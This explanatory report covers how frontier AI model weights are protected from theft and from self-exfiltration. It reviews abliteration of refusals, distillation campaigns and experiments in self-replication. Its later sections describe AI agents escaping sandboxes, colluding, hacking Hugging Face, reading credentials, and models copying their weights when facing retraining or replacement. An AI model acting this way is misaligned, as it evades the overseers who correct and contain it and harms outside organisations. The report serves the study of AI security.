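# Protecting AI Model Weights as Both an Anti-Diversion and a Safety Measure

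## What model weights are and the two reasons for guarding them

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training and uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file that stores them and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of the most advanced systems, often called frontier models, have always had a commercial reason to keep that file private. As the models grow more capable, the public also has a reason to want it protected, because someone who misused a copy could do harm well beyond the company that lost it.

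### A file that is expensive to make and cheap to copy

Today's general-purpose AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by a great many connections. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, which means almost nothing on its own. During training, an algorithm feeds the network examples, checks the output, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next attempt. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the same weights to make the model more useful and to make it refuse some requests.

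*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. By early 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers spend this money on computing time, training data and skilled labour, and the weights are the result of all three.

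Someone who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of training it. According to RAND, a thief would still need the computing power to run the model (a step called inference) and the model's architecture, the layout of the network that its designers fix before training. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, since it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know, and thought an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. In 2024, RAND estimated that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). At that price, the $78 million reported for training GPT-4 would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens. Both figures are out of date, but they give an idea of how much less a thief would spend than the developer did.

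The size of the file follows from a short sum:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

"Parameters" is the stricter term for all the numbers a model learns, most of which are connection strengths, but most writers on security call them all "weights". A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, would have two terabytes of weights. That fits on a portable hard drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about four and a half hours. Storing each number less precisely, in one byte, would halve the size and the transfer time. The parameter counts of leading closed models are mostly secret, though RAND judged in 2024 that frontier weights already reached terabytes and would grow.

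Two terabytes of weights can fit in a coat pocket, but a transfer that large is much easier to notice or block than the theft of a password. The weights are also a single, definite object that a developer can keep on a few machines and monitor. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a company's research know-how, which is spread over code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff, and which can leak in a conversation. Most people who use a model at work need only its answers, not access to the raw weights. So although know-how and training data matter too, a protective rule has the best chance of working when it covers the weights.

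None of this applies to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Once the weights are public, guarding one copy achieves nothing, and no one can recall the others.

### Protections in the file and protections around it

Suppose a user asks a commercial chatbot for help making a dangerous pathogen. The model may refuse, because its post-training rewarded such refusals. A separate program, usually a classifier, may block the request before the model answers, or block the answer before it reaches the user. If the user keeps trying, the company may notice the pattern and close the account.

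Only the refusal is a property of the weights. The classifier, the monitoring and the account ban are deployment safeguards, which a developer puts around a model on machines the developer runs. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction, between protections "baked into the model parameters" and external ones that monitor and control a system in use. A person who copies the weights gets the refusal but none of the deployment safeguards.

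Whoever holds the weights can also undo the model's trained refusals with a modest amount of further training on harmful examples. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that monitoring no longer matters once a thief runs the model independently, and that the thief can train away the built-in guardrails. Nevo concluded that almost nothing would then stop the holder from abusing the model.

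Some protections inside the weights file are harder to remove than others. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that this resists later tampering about ten times as well as defences added after training, though it may weaken some useful abilities. A determined person who has the weights can still try to supply the missing knowledge, and filtering works better for whole fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours.

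Guarding the weights also preserves the developer's ability to correct mistakes. While a model runs only on the company's servers, the company can repair a flaw for every user at once or withdraw the model. It can't do either with a copy that someone else is running.

### Theft by people and escape by the model

The first reason for guarding weights is to prevent **weight theft**, the unauthorised copying of weights by people, whether outsiders or insiders at the developer. Thieves can use the model without the developer's deployment safeguards, and they may have no reputation to protect or regulator to answer to. They could be anyone from amateur hackers to the intelligence services of major states.

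Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because a competent spy service does not announce its successes and copying a file leaves the original in place. Leaks have been documented, however. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and referred to press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral.

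The second reason concerns the model itself. A *misaligned* model tends to use its abilities in ways that conflict with what people intend. If such a model can write code and operate computers, it might try to get its own weights onto a machine that its developer does not control. **Self-exfiltration** occurs when a model copies its own weights outside its developer's control, or causes someone or something else to do so. A model that persuaded an engineer to upload the file would therefore have exfiltrated itself, as would one that got the file out through a hole in the network.

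In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on the strongest grade of protection, urged developers to treat advanced models as a new kind of insider threat. An outside thief has to get into the building or the network, but a model already runs on the machines that hold its weights, and a growing number of models have permission to run programs and use company systems. Defences against outsiders therefore do little against a model. Thiergart claims only that a model may turn out to be misaligned. In Thiergart's view, no containment could hold a system far more intelligent than people indefinitely, but strong containment could allow time to find something better.

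According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists background checks on staff and isolated environments around models as defences against insiders. The isolated environments are meant to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration.

Both theft and self-exfiltration are failures of **confidentiality**, the property that only those with permission can read or copy the weights. Computer security distinguishes this from **integrity**, the property that nobody has altered the weights, or the data and code that shaped them, without permission. A saboteur could gradually degrade a rival's model, or plant a hidden behaviour that appears only on a certain cue, without taking anything. Thiergart expects the temptation to sabotage rivals to grow once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, because a laboratory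 set back then might never catch up.

This distinction affects how rules should be written. A cap on how much data can leave a building will slow a thief but won't stop someone who changes a few weights in place. RAND's study, the usual starting point for security standards in this field, covers theft and deliberately leaves out integrity, so a standard taken straight from it would have the same gap.

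### Words that change meaning between the two fields

Several proposals for governing weights use nuclear material as a model because it too is dangerous, costly to produce and attractive to states. The comparison introduces terms that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that sets nuclear standards and inspects civil nuclear programmes, has defined with some care.

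*Nuclear safety* means running a plant properly, preventing accidents and limiting their consequences, to protect people and the environment from undue radiation. *Nuclear security* means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other intentional unauthorised acts involving nuclear material or facilities. It includes physical protection, which is the use of guards, locks and barriers against theft and sabotage. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) describes *nuclear safeguards* as "the technical means by which the IAEA verifies States' undertakings". The main undertaking is not to turn civil material into weapons.

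The IAEA acknowledges that no exact line separates safety from security. Roughly, security concerns intentional acts by people, while safety concerns harm from radiation whatever the cause. If the same distinction is applied to AI, weight theft is clearly a security matter. Self-exfiltration is harder to classify because it would be unauthorised and perhaps purposeful, but no person need have intended it. Under the IAEA's wording, it is closer to safety. The same locked room may protect against both threats, but different regulators could end up responsible for them.

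"Safeguards" is the word most likely to cause confusion. In AI it means almost any protective measure. Bengio and colleagues define a safeguard as something intended to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which includes a content filter or a trained refusal. In nuclear law it means inspection and accounting by an international body to find out whether a state is keeping its commitments. An inspector who counts fuel rods is checking on their owner, who remains responsible for protecting them from theft. An AI company that says it has strong safeguards and a diplomat who calls for safeguards on AI may therefore be talking about entirely different things. The terms "deployment safeguards" and "nuclear safeguards" distinguish the two meanings.

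In nuclear safeguards, "diversion" refers to misuse by the party that lawfully holds the material, though newcomers may misread this term too, taking it to mean theft. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, traces it to a 1961 IAEA document, which defined it as use "by a recipient State" of materials, facilities or equipment that the agency had supplied, for a military purpose or in breach of the agreement. The IAEA's current definition covers the use of nuclear material for purposes that the relevant agreement forbids. Under the most common type of agreement, this includes removing the material from peaceful activities for "purposes unknown". Carlson adds that a forbidden use counts as diversion even if nothing leaves the site. Specialists have not fully settled the term, and Carlson found it surprising that a concept that can send a country's case to the United Nations Security Council still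 lacked an accepted definition.

An outsider who copies AI weights commits theft, and the nuclear counterpart of defending against this is physical protection. Diversion in the nuclear sense would mean that a developer, or the government with power over it, puts weights it rightfully holds to a use it had promised to avoid. Guarding against this requires checks by another party, because stronger security does not stop someone who already has access. People who describe weight security as an "anti-diversion" measure usually have the outsider in mind, so it is worth asking whether they mean theft or diversion before copying any nuclear institution.

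### The decision

Anyone setting rules for weight security must first decide which threats the rules should cover. A rule aimed only at theft can focus on who has access to the system and what data leaves it. If the model itself is among the threats, the rule must also limit what the model can do on the machines where it runs, and if sabotage counts, it must cover changes to the weights as well as copying. Rule-makers must then decide how strong the protection should be, since each step up costs money and slows research. Protection that stops a criminal gang may not stop a major state's intelligence service, and RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, are meant to express this difference.

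Someone has to set the required level of protection for model weights, and someone has to verify that a developer has reached it. One body could do both, or two could split the roles, and the developer itself could in principle fill either one. The choice depends on the threats. A company has good commercial reasons to defend its weights against thieves, so it will do some of that without being required to. It has weaker reasons to pay for protection against harm that would fall mostly on others, and it cannot credibly certify its own restraint in using the weights.

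## Working out what a thief would gain

How strongly to guard a model's weights depends on how much harm their theft would add. A thief who could download something nearly as good for free gains little from the file, while one who gets abilities that no other available model has gains a great deal. The quantity to estimate is a difference:

added harm = harm with the stolen model − harm the same people could do with their best alternative

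OpenAI made an estimate of this kind in August 2025, before it published the weights of its two gpt-oss models. Publishing weights gives everyone what a thief would get, so the company faced the same problem as a developer worried about theft, but on a larger scale. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune (further train) the larger model until it reached the level of dangerous capability that OpenAI calls "High", in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology.

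In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking exercises and, with web browsing, at tasks related to creating biological threats. The trained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below OpenAI's "High" capability level. Compared with other open-weight models, it increased biological capability at most marginally. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

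OpenAI's team used training methods that few thieves could match, so the test probably overstates what most attackers would achieve. On the other hand, OpenAI was testing its own model. Comparing each model with the last open one also has a weakness, because every release raises the baseline, so each small increase can look harmless while the total keeps growing.

A developer could run the same test on a closed model by training away its refusals and pushing it towards the worst uses. The developer would then compare the result with the best open-weight model and with its own service with deployment safeguards switched on. Many thieves could already use that service under a false name.

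### What disappears on the first day

A stolen copy of a model runs without the deployment safeguards, and the developer can no longer repair or withdraw it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that a developer who publishes weights also loses the ability to limit how fast anyone can use the model and the chance to investigate abuse. The developer loses the same controls when weights are stolen.

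Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used its Claude models to automate attacks on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic considered the operator's methods consistent with state espionage. When security software recognised the operator's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The deployment safeguards did not prevent this, but because the work ran through Anthropic's servers, the company could eventually see it, disrupt it and share what it had learned with the authorities. Anthropic could not have seen this activity if the operator had been running a stolen copy of the model.

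The developer's safety tests also lose much of their value. Toh and Jain note that a test describes the model as it was when it was tested, and that whoever holds the weights can change the model afterwards.

### How long the refusals last

A stolen model keeps its trained refusals until someone removes them. According to Toh and Jain, researchers in 2023 undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. They did this by retraining the model on harmful examples. Newer techniques, which practitioners call *abliteration*, edit the weights directly, without this retraining.

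The original version is based on a 2024 finding about 13 chat models. When a model processes a request, it produces long lists of internal numbers, and the lists for harmful requests differ from those for harmless ones along roughly one direction. If someone alters the weights so that the model can no longer produce that difference, the model mostly stops refusing and otherwise behaves much as before. The edit requires a few hundred example prompts and a single graphics processor, and free software automates it.

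*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) tested whether newer models resist this better, using five pairs of open-weight models. Each pair had an older and a newer release from the Qwen, Gemma, OLMo or Mistral Small family. Every model got the same nominal search budget of 100 trials and the same cap on how far an edit could shift its choice of first word. Each edited model was then given 972 harmful prompts that had not been used in the search, and an automatic judge counted how many the model still refused.

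The newer releases were not consistently harder to strip of their refusals. After the original, direction-based edits, their refusal rates ranged from 1 percentage point below their predecessors' to 37 points above. After a more flexible method, which adjusts weight matrices without looking for a particular direction, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above. Only one increase, for OLMo under the direction-based methods, clearly exceeded the variation between runs on both of Young's ways of measuring it.

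These figures come from models far below frontier size. Four of the pairs had 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth was smaller. Young also ran the flexible method only once per model, with a small budget of 100 trials. A thief who has stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars can afford more, so the refusals that survived in this experiment might not survive a serious effort.

Defences have had mixed results. In one experiment that Young reviews, planting false directions in a model cut the success rate of an automated attack from 88.7% to 18%. In another, 79–98% of attacks still succeeded against models with defences built to resist harmful retraining when the attacker could try 96 variants of the edit, compared with 99% when there was no defence. Small changes in the attack can overturn a finding that a defence is durable, and a thief who has the weights can keep trying.

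Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it more capable. Young cites a test in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, on a scale from 0 to 1, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edits can also damage other abilities, and Young found that the cap on first-word changes did not reliably limit the damage. An estimate of added harm should therefore measure what the stripped model can do rather than how often it refuses. Still, it would be unwise to assume that refusals would delay a thief for long.

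### What the thief still has to supply

A thief would first need enough computing power to run the model. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to the trade site Forkast. The file alone would fill 20 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and running the model takes further memory for the text it is working on. A criminal group could plausibly rent that many chips. Running thousands of copies at once, as a large spying or hacking campaign might require, takes a data centre.

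The thief also needs engineers who can get the model running. The developer of an open-weight model usually publishes instructions and software for running it, and volunteers fix the problems that users report. Someone who steals a closed model gets none of that help unless they steal the software too. They may have to rebuild the programs that spread the model across many chips, and asking for help in public when its output is garbled would expose them. A state with its own AI companies already has engineers who do this work, while a criminal group would have to recruit them.

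Finally, the developer keeps training new versions and fixing faults after the theft, and the thief can get these improvements only by stealing again or doing the training independently. Other developers also publish better models, so the stolen copy's advantage shrinks over time even though it keeps all its abilities.

### The free alternative

Open-weight models are the baseline for measuring what a thief would gain, because anyone can download them. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. The gap was wider for hacking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* series put the leading open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the hacking gap at four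 to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) quotes a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. On that evidence, the advantage from stealing a leading model now ends sooner than it once did.

The measured gap may still understate the real one. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, used 17 sets of test questions. It found that open models lag by four to six months on public sets, but by eight to ten months on private ones. One possible explanation is that developers tune their models, on purpose or by accident, to questions they have seen. If so, private tests would be the better guide to a thief's advantage.

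Developers also withhold some models from the general public, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models. A thief who stole the weights of such a model could gain a longer lead than comparisons of publicly available models suggest.

### Copying the abilities without the file

A rival can also obtain much of a model's ability by **distillation**, which means training a new model on the original's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over companies that use networks of fake accounts to distill other developers' models.

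In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They judged that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy and has significantly shortened their timelines and reduced their costs.

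Some of the advisory's details do not fit together. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, yet OpenAI released GPT-5 only in August 2025. The agencies also give little of the underlying evidence for outsiders to check. Anthropic's figures, which come from the company's own service, are more specific:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic counted |
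|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The campaigns ran for different lengths of time, so comparing their totals can mislead. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average if Moonshot's campaign ran for the full three months. Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Much of the effort went into recovering Claude's *reasoning traces*, the steps a model writes out before its answer, because they make especially good training material.

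The number of exchanges a campaign collects does not directly measure how much ability is gained. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the subject, reports that distillation in its own research brought significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, wrote in an April 2026 memo that the campaigns let foreign developers release models that *appear* to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). These models may be less capable than they appear, particularly on public tests.

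Distillation and theft both leave behind the original developer's deployment safeguards, which matters for safety. Anthropic adds that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about either. But a distiller needs its own model and the computing power to train it, can copy only a model it can access, and gets an imperfect imitation. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models. Someone who steals the weights gets the whole model at once, can read its reasoning and ask it unlimited questions, and could then distil from the stolen copy indefinitely.

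### If distillation becomes harder

Blocking distillation could make the weights a more tempting target. A company that has relied on training its models on a competitor's outputs would lose its cheapest source of progress. If the American agencies are right about how much the leading Chinese developers depend on distillation, their open-weight models would also fall further behind, so a stolen frontier model would keep its advantage over them for longer.

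The little evidence available shows distillers moving to an easier service instead. Anthropic watched Zhipu try to copy the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, and give up when the model's deployment safeguards degraded the results. Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they judged the protections weaker. The US agencies also describe systems that automatically switch to another access route when a developer blocks one.

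That is to be expected while easier services remain, and it is little evidence of what would happen if every leading developer closed them. Anthropic's record of suspicious requests also would not reveal a plan to break into its network. Distillation and weight theft require different skills, too. A company that can manage thousands of fake accounts may have no way into a guarded data centre, though a state that wanted to help it might. The possibility that blocked distillers would turn to theft is a good reason to strengthen weight security alongside defences against distillation, but a poor reason to leave distillation alone, since that would mean accepting a large and certain loss to avoid an uncertain one.

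### Leaks, thefts and stolen access

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, whereas Bengio and colleagues said they knew of no confirmed theft. The difference is mostly about what counts as theft.

In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early-access customers posted a compressed version of a Mistral model. Nobody had to break in, because both developers had already sent the files outside the company. Neither case is theft if theft means an intruder taking weights from a developer's systems, but the public gained the same access as if an intruder had posted them. A rule that also covers misuse of legitimate access should count both.

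Most incidents reported since then did not involve weights. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos, according to Security Management, a trade magazine. Unauthorised use is serious, but the model stays on the developer's servers and the developer can cut the user off. The same was true in another of Anthropic's cases, in which criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Axios also mentioned the 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets, which are know-how and not a trained model.

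The record therefore gives no usable rate for weight theft. It does show that weights have leaked through people the developer trusted, and that well-funded companies will put great effort into copying a leading model's abilities. It is unknown whether any of these companies, or a government behind them, has also stolen the weights.

### A six-month lead in two pairs of hands

Suppose that someone steals a model six months ahead of the best open-weight one, and that open-weight models catch up at a steady pace. The thief's monthly advantage then falls in a straight line, from its full value on the day of the theft to zero six months later. If getting the copy to work takes some time, the thief misses the most valuable part:

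share of the advantage left = ((lead − set-up time) ÷ lead)²

The square appears because a delay reduces both the number of months the thief has left and the advantage in each of them. In an invented example, the delay is one month for a state with its own AI industry and three months for a criminal group. With a six-month lead, the state keeps (5/6)², or about 69% of the possible advantage, and the criminals keep (3/6)², or 25%. With a lead of only four months, the criminals' share drops to about 6%.

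For the state, this sum probably understates the gain. It has the computing power to run many copies, and it can use the stolen model to improve its own, so part of the advantage would last beyond the six months. Secrecy also matters a lot to it, because spies who work through a commercial service risk exposure, as happened to the Russian-speaking operator whose targets and methods Anthropic published. The gain would be smaller, though, if the state started less than six months behind, which is possible because its companies already distil American models and may have newer systems than the ones they publish.

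The criminal group starts from a lower baseline but has less use for the added capability of a stolen model. Extortion gangs already get substantial help from ordinary commercial models. Anthropic describes affiliates of the group ShinyHunters using models well below Anthropic's strongest to take full control of one victim's cloud systems about three hours after stealing a single access token. A better model would let such a group attack better-defended targets, and no one could switch it off. For a few months, those advantages might justify the effort of setting up the model.

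The steady decline also doesn't hold where a model must pass a threshold of capability before it can cause the harm. If the stolen model can guide someone through making a biological weapon and no open-weight model can, the relevant figure is the chance of an attack in each month of the lead, multiplied by the number of months. Even a small monthly chance could outweigh everything else in the estimate. Who holds the weights matters as much as what the model can do, because a group that only wants money has little reason to attempt an attack.

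Criminals are the less capable of the two thieves, but they could do wider damage because they might publish the weights. ShinyHunters usually steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. A developer that paid to keep its weights private would have no proof that the group had deleted its copies. If the weights were published, volunteers would soon remove the model's refusals and adapt it to run on cheaper machines, and the best free model would immediately be six months more advanced.

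## Deciding whether to guard against the model itself

Spies and extortion gangs have obvious uses for a stolen model. It is less obvious why a model would copy out its own weights, or whether it could, and rules that also guard against this cost more than rules aimed only at people. Self-exfiltration requires something in the model's training or instructions that leads it to try, access to the weights, a way to get them out, and somewhere else to run. The first condition does not imply that the model wants anything. All four have to be present at once, so strong evidence for one can't make up for missing evidence for another.

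A developer can lose its weights to a model that cannot keep itself running after it escapes. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic points out that an escaped copy could do harm even if it never managed to operate on its own, because people might steal it from an outside server with weaker security.

### Somewhere to run

Researchers know the most about this part because they can test it safely on their own machines. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested *agents*, which are models connected to tools that let them run commands and act on the results. Each agent got a single prompt telling it to break into a second machine, copy a model's weights and software there, and start the copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests.

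| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 124 | 77 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 59 | 11 | 16 |

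The success rate of Anthropic's models, excluding refusals, rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. In a separate trial, the smaller Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

The closed models copied Qwen's weights because they could not reach their own, which stayed on Anthropic's and OpenAI's servers, so the experiment did not test whether a model could get to guarded weights. It also made the break-in easy. Each target had one simple flaw, no layered defences and enough graphics processors to run the copy, and the prompt named the machine to attack. Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines on the open internet is probably the main obstacle now. Size is another obstacle, since the larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes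 and Kimi K3 is 13 times as large.

A copy also has to stay running, and someone or something has to pay for that. *SOCK* (2025), a proposal for a standard self-replication test, notes that earlier experiments often left out persistence and gave too little weight to the cost of computing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, has a set of tests called RepliBench, some of which involve obtaining resources. But according to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, RepliBench covers the component skills and not the whole chain. In 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks when it had ten tries at each, but a model could do that well on the component skills and still fail to combine them.

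### A reason to leave

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no hidden goals that would lead Mythos Preview to try to operate on its own, but that the model occasionally ignored instructions and common sense to get past a technical obstacle. In fewer than two responses in a million, the model was also dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice. Anthropic concluded that if the model ever did try to copy weights out, the most likely cause would be an extreme work-around of this kind, perhaps during a long task that an outside copy would help to finish. An obstacle as ordinary as a permissions error could prompt the attempt.

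Anthropic later tested how training produces such behaviour by deliberately training a model on 80 exercises that models had cheated on or could have (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), attacked surrounding systems and those of outside companies, and tampered with its own scoring. It behaved worse than it had before this training, and worse than several models that Anthropic has released. Anthropic does not list copying weights among the behaviours. Another AI model made up the responses to every command, so the experiment is evidence about what the model was willing to try, not whether it would have succeeded.

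In tests, models have tried to copy themselves more often when researchers gave them a motive. Air and colleagues review three such tests. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues put models under operational pressure and gave them access to a computing cluster, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues told models they were about to be replaced, and some tried to copy their weights to another server. The same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then copied out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control group.

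These rates come from experiments designed to provoke the behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how often it would occur in ordinary work. Measured skill at replication rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but no model tried to replicate spontaneously in AISI's evaluations during that period.

### What happened at OpenAI in July 2026

None of these tests put a model against the defences of a real AI company, but an accident did. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes it as a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent research model that it never meant to release. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the deployment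 safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

By OpenAI's account, agents began leaving messages for one another on the shared service in May, during training, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed signs of both at about that time. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked the service offline, and responders then discovered the takeover. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed off the flaw and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet early on 8 July, less than two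 days after the rebuilt service came online.

From 11 to 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, collected credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, yet they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

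On 19 July agents also took full control of an OpenAI machine underneath the shared service, moved through the connected network, and gained administrator control of a cluster in OpenAI's cloud. They read 956 stored secrets (such as keys and passwords), including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security-monitoring tool. They also set up internet-facing connections that may have exposed part of the research infrastructure. Ten days earlier, agents had begun trying to replace a trusted file on the shared service with their own version. This was a breach of integrity, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran the file.

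OpenAI did not get the alert that led to a full response until 19 July, more than three weeks after the takeover in June, eleven days after the agents got back online and eight days after they first broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face had noticed the breach before OpenAI did, and announced on 16 July that an unknown attacker had entered its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI connected the two investigations on 20 July and went public on 21 July.

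The final alert came at 12:03 UTC, but responders did not begin shutting down the test runs until 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In between, according to OpenAI's timeline, the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43 and gained full control of the underlying machine at 15:59. A two-terabyte weights file could leave over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less time than responders took to begin the shutdown.

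### What OpenAI reports about the weights

OpenAI mentions its models' weights only in describing how it locked them down. By 23 July it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked down the weights, although it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It moved the family's checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) into restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began replacing the cryptographic keys that protect the checkpoints.

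OpenAI does not report that any agent looked for weights, opened them or copied them. It also does not state that the weights were out of the agents' reach, or whether any of the 956 secrets could have unlocked the storage that held them. METR can't answer these questions, because its investigation stopped at 13 July and left out the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The public record therefore includes no report of attempted self-exfiltration, but it isn't detailed enough to show that an attempt would have failed.

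The agents did find a way to send files out, at least small ones. They kept data and tools on an outside account whose login details someone had leaked, and nobody at OpenAI noticed for several days. But the largest single file for which OpenAI gives a size was 731 megabytes, and it was moving into OpenAI's systems. Two terabytes of weights would be more than 2,700 times as large, so an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave in a given time, could have stopped such a file even where the network boundary failed.

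### The other incidents of that summer

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running in an outside company's test environment, where someone had left internet access open by mistake, so they could reach the internet without breaking out. The models had been told they had no internet access, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Anthropic blames partly this set-up and partly the models, which may have explained away signs that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

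According to a letter from Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. The letter lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach, and how a model had tried to obtain funds and how close it came to succeeding. The question about funds matters because an escaped model would need to pay for computing or steal it.

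AISI reported its own incident on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with the deployment safeguards against hacking removed. The model took unauthorised actions online, which, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*, included creating fake identities and trying to persuade real people to approve malicious code. A model that can do this might also trick an employee into releasing weights.

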